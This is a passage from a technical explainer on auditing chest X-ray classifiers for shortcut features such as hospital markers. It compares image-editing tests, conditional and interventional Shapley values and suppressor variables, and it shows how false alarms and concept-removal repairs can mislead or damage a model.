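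When the models answered without written reasoning, the share of correct answers that passed ranged from about 3.5% for Gemma3-4B to 34% for MedGemma-4B, both on the ImaGenome dataset. Xiong and colleagues conclude that many correct answers do not depend on the region the radiologists marked.

That conclusion is plausible, but an answer could fail for other reasons. RadEdit may not have fully removed the finding, or the other lung may have shown it too. The control redraws most of the radiograph, a far larger change than the edit it is meant to check, so it could change even an answer that depends on the marked region. Some failures could also come from a model's tendency to say yes, which will often give the right answer whatever the region shows, because the questions concern findings that radiologists had marked as present. The low pass rates are therefore not evidence that the models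 relied on markers or other shortcuts.

### When the edit changes more than the marker

An image editor trained on hospital data can reproduce the correlation that the auditor is trying to break. *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (Kumar, Kriz and colleagues, 2025) trained an image generator to edit chest X-rays according to a written prompt. When prompted to remove an enlarged heart, the generator also removed the patient's pacemaker, although it left other devices in place. Pacemakers and enlarged hearts often occur together, and the generator had apparently learned to associate them. A classifier that relied only on the pacemaker would have changed its answer, and an auditor could have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on the heart.

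The same error could produce the false alarm about the hospital marker. Suppose a generator has learned that the marker and pneumonia go together, so when it erases the marker from a sick patient's image, it also removes the lung opacity in a fifth of cases. At the first hospital, the model that uses only opacity answers "pneumonia" on 405 of the 450 marked images of sick patients. The edit would change about 81 of these answers, or 16% of the answers on all 500 marked images, even though the marker has no effect on the model. Testing the same generator by having it erase an empty corner might not reveal the problem, because it changes the lungs only when it is told to remove the marker.

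After editing the marker, the auditor can copy every pixel outside its small rectangle back from the original image, which keeps the lungs unchanged. This is not possible for features spread across the whole image, such as the patient's age or the scanner's characteristic noise.

Some generative edits change many features on purpose. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generator to make COVID-negative radiographs resemble positive ones, and the reverse. It altered the lungs, the markers and the edges of the image together, and the classifiers reliably assigned the results to the new class. The edits were useful for finding which features differed between the two collections. But because those features all changed at once, the team needed the separate marker swap to find out which ones affected the classifiers' output.

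Even an edit confined to the marker can leave a trace, such as a smooth patch where the film should be grainy. If the auditor both erases markers from some images and pastes them into others, the two results can help separate the trace from the marker. Let $e$ be the effect of having the marker and $t$ the effect of the trace, and suppose both are the same in the two sets of images. Then

$$\text{change after erasing} = -e + t, \qquad \text{change after pasting} = e + t.$$

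The marker's effect, $e$, is half the difference between the second change and the first. If erasing the marker lowers the pneumonia probability by 0.02 and pasting it in raises it by 0.12, the marker's effect is 0.07 and the trace's effect is 0.05. In the COVID-19 test, the two marker swaps moved the output in opposite directions, so a trace that pushed both outputs the same way could not explain the result.

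Pasting in the marker also helps when a model responds to either of two cues. In the Spanish collection that Pedersen and colleagues studied, the "R" always appeared together with one manufacturer's image noise. If either cue alone were enough for a model, erasing the "R" would change nothing because the noise would remain. Pasting an "R" into an image from the other manufacturer's scanner could show that the model responds to the "R".

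An edited image can also be so unlike a normal radiograph that the model's answer reveals little about how it reads one. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every radiograph with random noise or a photograph of a cat. When Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma answered questions about whether a finding was present, they always answered no. Gemma often declined to answer about the cat, and its output stated that "there is no chest". A fall in accuracy under these conditions mostly reflects a model's default answer and how often that answer is correct.

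Black rectangles over the lungs are a milder version of the same problem, but they worked better than realistic edits when Xiong and colleagues used both to find the region that mattered most to a model's answer. The regions found with black boxes had an average overlap of 37.9% with the boxes radiologists had drawn, compared with 32.3% when RadEdit redrew each region. A black box removes everything beneath it, which gives a stronger signal, but some of that signal may be the model's reaction to the box. An auditor rarely has to choose between a black box and a realistic edit when the marker is on a dark background, because a black patch there looks much like a radiograph that never had a marker.

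## What an association tells an auditor, and what a false alarm costs

A paired edit can show that the model does not use the marker, but the marker's correlation of 0.64 with the model's answers remains. That correlation comes from the hospital's images, and the auditor has to decide what to do with it. Researchers have faced the same problem with Shapley values, a popular way of dividing a model's output among its input features. They disagree about whether a feature the model does not use should get any credit for being correlated with one it does.

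### Credit for an unused feature

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides what a group of players earns together. Players join the group one at a time in random order, and each gets the average amount by which the earnings rise when they join. To explain a model, researchers treat the features as players. Let $v(S)$ be the output to expect from the model when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Two features can join in two orders, so the credit for the second is

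$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{2\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})\big].$$

Suppose $x_1$ measures opacity and $x_2$ measures how prominent the marker is. Both are standard normal with correlation $\rho$, and the model uses only opacity, so $f = x_1$. Calculating $v(\{2\})$ requires an assumption about an image's opacity when only its marker is known.

The *conditional* version averages the output over images with the same marker value. Images with prominent markers tend to have more opacity, and for normal variables with these properties the average is $\mathbb{E}[x_1 \mid x_2] = \rho x_2$. The *interventional* version fixes the marker at that value and draws the opacity from all images, regardless of their markers, so the average is zero.

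| Known features | Conditional $v$ | Interventional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Opacity | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| Marker | $\rho x_2$ | 0 |
| Both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

Substituting the conditional column into the formula gives

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\rho x_2 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_1) = \frac{\rho x_2}{2},$$

and the interventional column gives $\phi_2 = 0$. Opacity gets the rest of the output, which is $x_1 - \rho x_2/2$ in the conditional version and $x_1$ in the interventional one.

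Suppose $\rho = 0.8$ and an image has average opacity ($x_1 = 0$) and a very prominent marker ($x_2 = 2$). The model's output is 0, its average, but the conditional version attributes an increase of 0.8 to the marker and a decrease of 0.8 to opacity. Because the output equals the opacity, $\rho$ is also the marker's Pearson score. The marker's conditional credit is therefore half the product of its Pearson score and its value, and it raises the same false alarm.

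Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the interventional version is the right one. They distinguish a feature of the real object from the number fed into the program. The patient's illness links the marker and the opacity in the hospital, but a person can change one of the program's inputs without changing the other, and only the inputs cause the output. Explaining the output therefore requires breaking the link between the inputs, as the interventional version does.

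Janzing and colleagues criticized the theory behind SHAP, a widely used software package. SHAP's creators had defined a feature's credit conditionally but computed the interventional version as an approximation because it was easier. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the approximation had been the right quantity all along, and that attempts to "improve" it were making it worse. They also ran numerical tests on linear models, in which the interventional version had smaller errors. But they measured error against each feature's coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average, which is the interventional credit for a linear model, so the tests add little to the causal argument.

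Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, state the same objection as a rule they call Dummy: a feature that can never change the output should get zero credit. Conditional Shapley values break this rule on real data. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression in 442 patients from ten measurements. The model used only three of them, yet the other seven also got credit. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it is sensitive to a feature it never uses.

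They also found a problem with continuous features such as concept scores. If no two cases share a value on any feature, the value of any one feature identifies the case. The conditional version, calculated directly from the data, then gives every feature equal credit, whatever the model does. Averaging over similar values avoids this, but the credits then depend on how similar the values have to be.

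### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is right for every purpose. Janizek later led the work on VCR and the hospital marker example.

They illustrate the difference with a model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. The model does not receive body mass index (BMI). The interventional version gives BMI no credit, and the conditional version gives it some, because BMI is correlated with the features the model uses.

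Chen and colleagues recommend interventional Shapley values for a rejected loan applicant. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and reset the features one by one to their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because for a model of this kind a feature's interventional credit equals the change in log-odds from resetting it. The method still suits the applicant, who wants to know how much each reset would change the prediction.

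One study recommends spreading credit across correlated features when a biologist is looking for genes that affect a drug response. It used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a Lasso regression, which tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking, which spreads credit across correlated genes, recovered more of the 40 than the interventional ranking because it could credit true causes that the model had dropped. A different regression, which spreads weight across correlated genes, did about as well with interventional credit. It took seconds to fit, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours.

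An auditor who asks whether the marker changes the model's answers is in the applicant's position. Chen and colleagues say that being true to the model is best for most applications of explainable AI. But a hospital may also want to know which patients its model flags more often, whatever the reason, and an association measures this directly. If the model flags more patients from one ward, staff there will have more alerts to handle even if the model cannot identify the ward. Chen and colleagues add that conditional credit can help detect when a model depends on a sensitive feature its developers left out, through other features correlated with it.

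*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts Aas, Jullum and Løland's objection that the interventional version tests the model on combinations of features that never occur, which can produce implausibly large credits when features are highly correlated. This matters less for a radiograph's marker, because a radiograph of clear lungs with the "wrong" marker still looks ordinary, than for features such as a patient's frailty and skeleton, where the test could pair a frail patient with a young athlete's bones.

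### Features that help a model without predicting the disease

So far the dispute has been about features that are associated with disease but the model does not use. A model can also use a feature that is not associated with the disease.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simplified formula, glucose is

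$$G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and $U$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients, and breakfast has nothing to do with who has it. Yet a good model needs to know about breakfast. If the glucose reading is 130, the probability of diabetes is about 87% when $C = 40$ and about 1% when $C = 80$, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading.

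Breakfast is a *suppressor variable*, a feature that improves predictions by helping the model remove irrelevant variation from another feature. A radiograph could contain one too. Suppose that the brightness of the lungs is $x_1 = z + \eta$, where $z$ is the disease signal and $\eta$ is the exposure setting of the machine, and that the brightness of an empty corner is $x_2 = \eta$. A model that subtracts the corner from the lungs recovers the disease signal exactly:

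$$f = x_1 - x_2 = z.$$

If exposure is unrelated to disease, the corner's brightness has zero correlation with both the disease and the model's output. But if we set the corner to a fixed brightness and leave the lungs unchanged, the output becomes $z + \eta$ plus a constant. When $z$ and $\eta$ have equal variance, the output's correlation with the disease signal falls from 1 to 0.71. So intervening on the corner has a large effect on the output, even though the corner's brightness has no association with it.

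*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes how popular explanation methods treat such a feature. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and both the interventional and conditional versions of SHAP give it credit. Switching to the conditional version doesn't remove the credit, because the corner adds information about the disease once the lung brightness is known. If $z$ and $\eta$ are independent standard normal variables, the corner's credit is $-\eta$ in the interventional version and $(z - \eta)/4$ in the conditional one.

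Wilming and colleagues regard this credit as a mistake. Under their definition, a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target, here the disease. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) therefore treats credit for a suppressor as a false positive, even though the model uses the suppressor. An auditor who wants to know which features the model uses would call the same credit correct.

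The linear activation pattern, which Stefan Haufe and others proposed in 2014, assigns no importance to suppressors. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which is the numerator of the Pearson score, so it is also a correlational audit. It would correctly find no association for the corner's brightness, but it would also flag the unused hospital marker.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, go further and question whether it makes sense to say that a model "uses" a suppressor. They point out that in an example like the one above, intervening on the suppressor, by which they mean changing it in the world, would not change the output. If a technician raises the exposure, the lungs and the corner both become brighter, and the subtraction cancels the change. But an auditor who edits only the corner changes the output. For a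 laterality marker, the two interventions have the same effect on the output, because placing a different marker on the film doesn't alter the lungs.

The disagreement arises largely because people need different information from an audit. Haufe and colleagues describe a developer who wants to remove unused inputs, a physician who wants to know whether a model relies on features with no biological relevance, and a regulator who wants to know whether race or sex unduly affects decisions. The developer only needs to know whether the model uses a feature, but the regulator also needs to know why, because a model may use a protected attribute to remove its influence from other inputs. No single score can provide all this information. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) likewise separates a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical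 relation to the target.

However, calling suppressors unimportant would be risky in a safety audit. The corner is useful only while its brightness reflects the exposure. If another hospital's software turns every corner black, the model will mistake changes in exposure for changes in the lungs. An auditor should report the model's dependence on the corner even though it does no harm in the current images.

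### Four combinations of association and effect

An auditor who has measured both the association and the interventional effect can place a feature in one of four groups. "Association" here means association with the model's output on the probe set, and "no effect" means any effect is too small to matter.

| Association | Effect | What the auditor may report | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
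| Yes | Yes | The model uses the feature, with the size and direction that the edits show | Decide whether the use is legitimate. If it is a shortcut, repair the model and test it again |
| Yes | No | The feature goes along with the model's answers in these images, but the model does not use it | Leave the model alone. Break the correlation before training any model on these images |
| No | Yes | The model uses the feature, although its answers do not follow it in these images | Find out why, and test the model where the feature relates differently to the disease |
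| No | No | The tests found no sign of use | No repair. Test again if the model or the patients change |

When a feature has both an association and an effect, the auditor should still use the edits to determine the effect's direction, since the association can have the wrong sign. The effect alone doesn't make the feature a shortcut. Lung opacity, for example, has both an association and an effect, and a pneumonia model should use it.

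The hospital marker has an association but no effect. This is a warning about the data rather than a defect of the model, because a model trained on those images could learn the marker. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, show how much such a correlation can matter. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 9,600 photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one version of the data, on half of each in another, and on none in a third. The table gives each network's AUC on new photographs.

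| Watermark in training | Tested on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested on half of each | Tested on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks in the first row learned to use the watermark, and their performance fell when the watermark no longer predicted the animal. Networks that saw the watermark equally often on cats and dogs performed about the same everywhere. A hospital that plans to fine-tune a sound model on its own radiographs should therefore take the marker's correlation seriously and, before training, either balance the marker across sick and well patients or cover it.

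An unused marker can also lead the auditor to a feature the model does use. If the marker has no effect on the model's answers, its association with them must come from another feature that does. This will often be the disease, but it could be a second shortcut, such as noise from the scanner that adds the marker. If the marker still correlates with the answers among patients with the same diagnosis and similar severity, the auditor should look for a second shortcut.

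A feature with an effect but no association may be a suppressor, which may be worth keeping. It may also be a shortcut that needs repair but is hidden by one of the cancellations described earlier.

### Repairs for a reliance that does not exist

If the hospital believes the false alarm and tries to stop the model from using the marker, the simplest repair is to paint over the marker in every radiograph before the model receives it. This would waste only the staff's time.

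Deleting the marker from the model's internal activations can do real damage. In the earlier two-axis example, the difference of averages gave a marker direction that tilts toward opacity, along $(0.8, 1)$. Removing that direction from every image's activations changes the output from $x_1$, the opacity value, to

$$0.61x_1 - 0.49x_2.$$

The model ignored the marker before the repair, and now the marker lowers its output. The output's correlation with opacity has fallen from 1 to 0.60. Its correlation with the marker has fallen from 0.8 to exactly zero, because $0.61 \times 0.8 = 0.49$ (up to rounding). If the auditor repeats the correlational audit, the repair will seem to have worked, although it created the reliance it was meant to remove.

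Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found this kind of damage in text classifiers. They studied a method that repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect an unwanted concept and removes the direction it finds. When they applied it to a text classifier that did not use the concept, the text classifier either began using it or became less accurate at its main task, however strongly the concept and task were correlated. In their other experiments, stronger correlations made the method remove more of the useful information, until the text classifier was guessing at random.

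A standard linear classifier trained to detect a concept can provably give weight to features of the main task as well, even when the concept has its own separate features in the activations and those features identify it perfectly. This tilt occurs when the main-task features help to separate the examples closest to the classifier's decision boundary.

Kumar and colleagues point out that deleting a feature can lower accuracy simply because it also removes information that the main task needs. A team that acted on a false alarm could take this drop as proof that the model had used the feature and that the deletion was necessary.

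More careful deletion may reduce the harm. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues estimate directions for the unwanted concept and the main task together, and require them to be at right angles (*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, 2023). On standard image and text benchmarks, their method was better than earlier ones at removing only the unwanted concept. It needs labels for both the concept and the task, and its right-angle assumption holds in the two-axis example but may not hold in a real network.

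If the hospital retrains the model on its own radiographs without balancing them, it may also teach the model to use the marker for the first time. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) proves that removing a shortcut a linear model does use can increase its reliance on another. In one of its examples, removing one of two correlated shortcuts raised the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1. Removing a shortcut therefore calls for caution even when the alarm is correct.

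### Rejected models and missed shortcuts

A hospital might reject the model instead of repairing it. Because the marker's correlation grows with accuracy, rejecting models for a high marker score penalises the more accurate ones. Suppose a cautious committee compares the earlier models, which were right 75% and 90% of the time, and picks the less accurate one because its marker score is 0.40 rather than 0.64. Among 1,000 patients, half of them with pneumonia, that model would miss 125 cases and wrongly diagnose pneumonia in 125 healthy patients. The other model would make 50 errors of each kind.

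Checking an alarm against a heatmap may not reveal that it is false. Clark and colleagues applied five heatmap methods to their cat and dog networks. When the watermark was present, the heatmaps typically gave its area about twice the average importance, regardless of which photographs the network had been trained on. They also compared networks trained with the watermark tied to the animal against networks trained with it on half the photographs of each animal. Whether the test photograph had the watermark explained 61% to 70% of the variation in the watermark's importance, while the difference in training explained only 2% or 3%.

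Some of the importance the heatmaps assigned to the watermark may have been real. A network trained with the watermark on half the images of each animal could use it as a suppressor, to recover what it partly hides. Even networks that had never seen a watermark did somewhat worse when it appeared, so it affected their outputs too. But the heatmaps barely separated networks that had learned the watermark as a shortcut from networks that had not, so an auditor who saw it highlighted would probably become more confident in a false alarm.

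False alarms also take up time that the auditor could spend on real shortcuts. Suppose that 50 features correlate with a model's pneumonia predictions at a hospital, but the model uses only two of them as shortcuts. The auditor has time to test ten by editing images. If the order of the list is unrelated to which features the model uses, the auditor has a 64% chance of testing neither shortcut and only a 4% chance of testing both. After finding ten harmless features, the auditor might conclude that the model is sound.

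All of these consequences depend on whether the auditor tests each association before anyone acts on it. If so, a false alarm about the marker requires only one editing experiment. With 200 radiographs, that means 200 edited images and 200 control edits, or 400 extra queries to the model. No editor can change something like frailty without changing other things in the image, so the auditor may have to stop at the association. The auditor should then report that the model's answers correlate with frailty in these images, and that nobody has established whether the model uses it.
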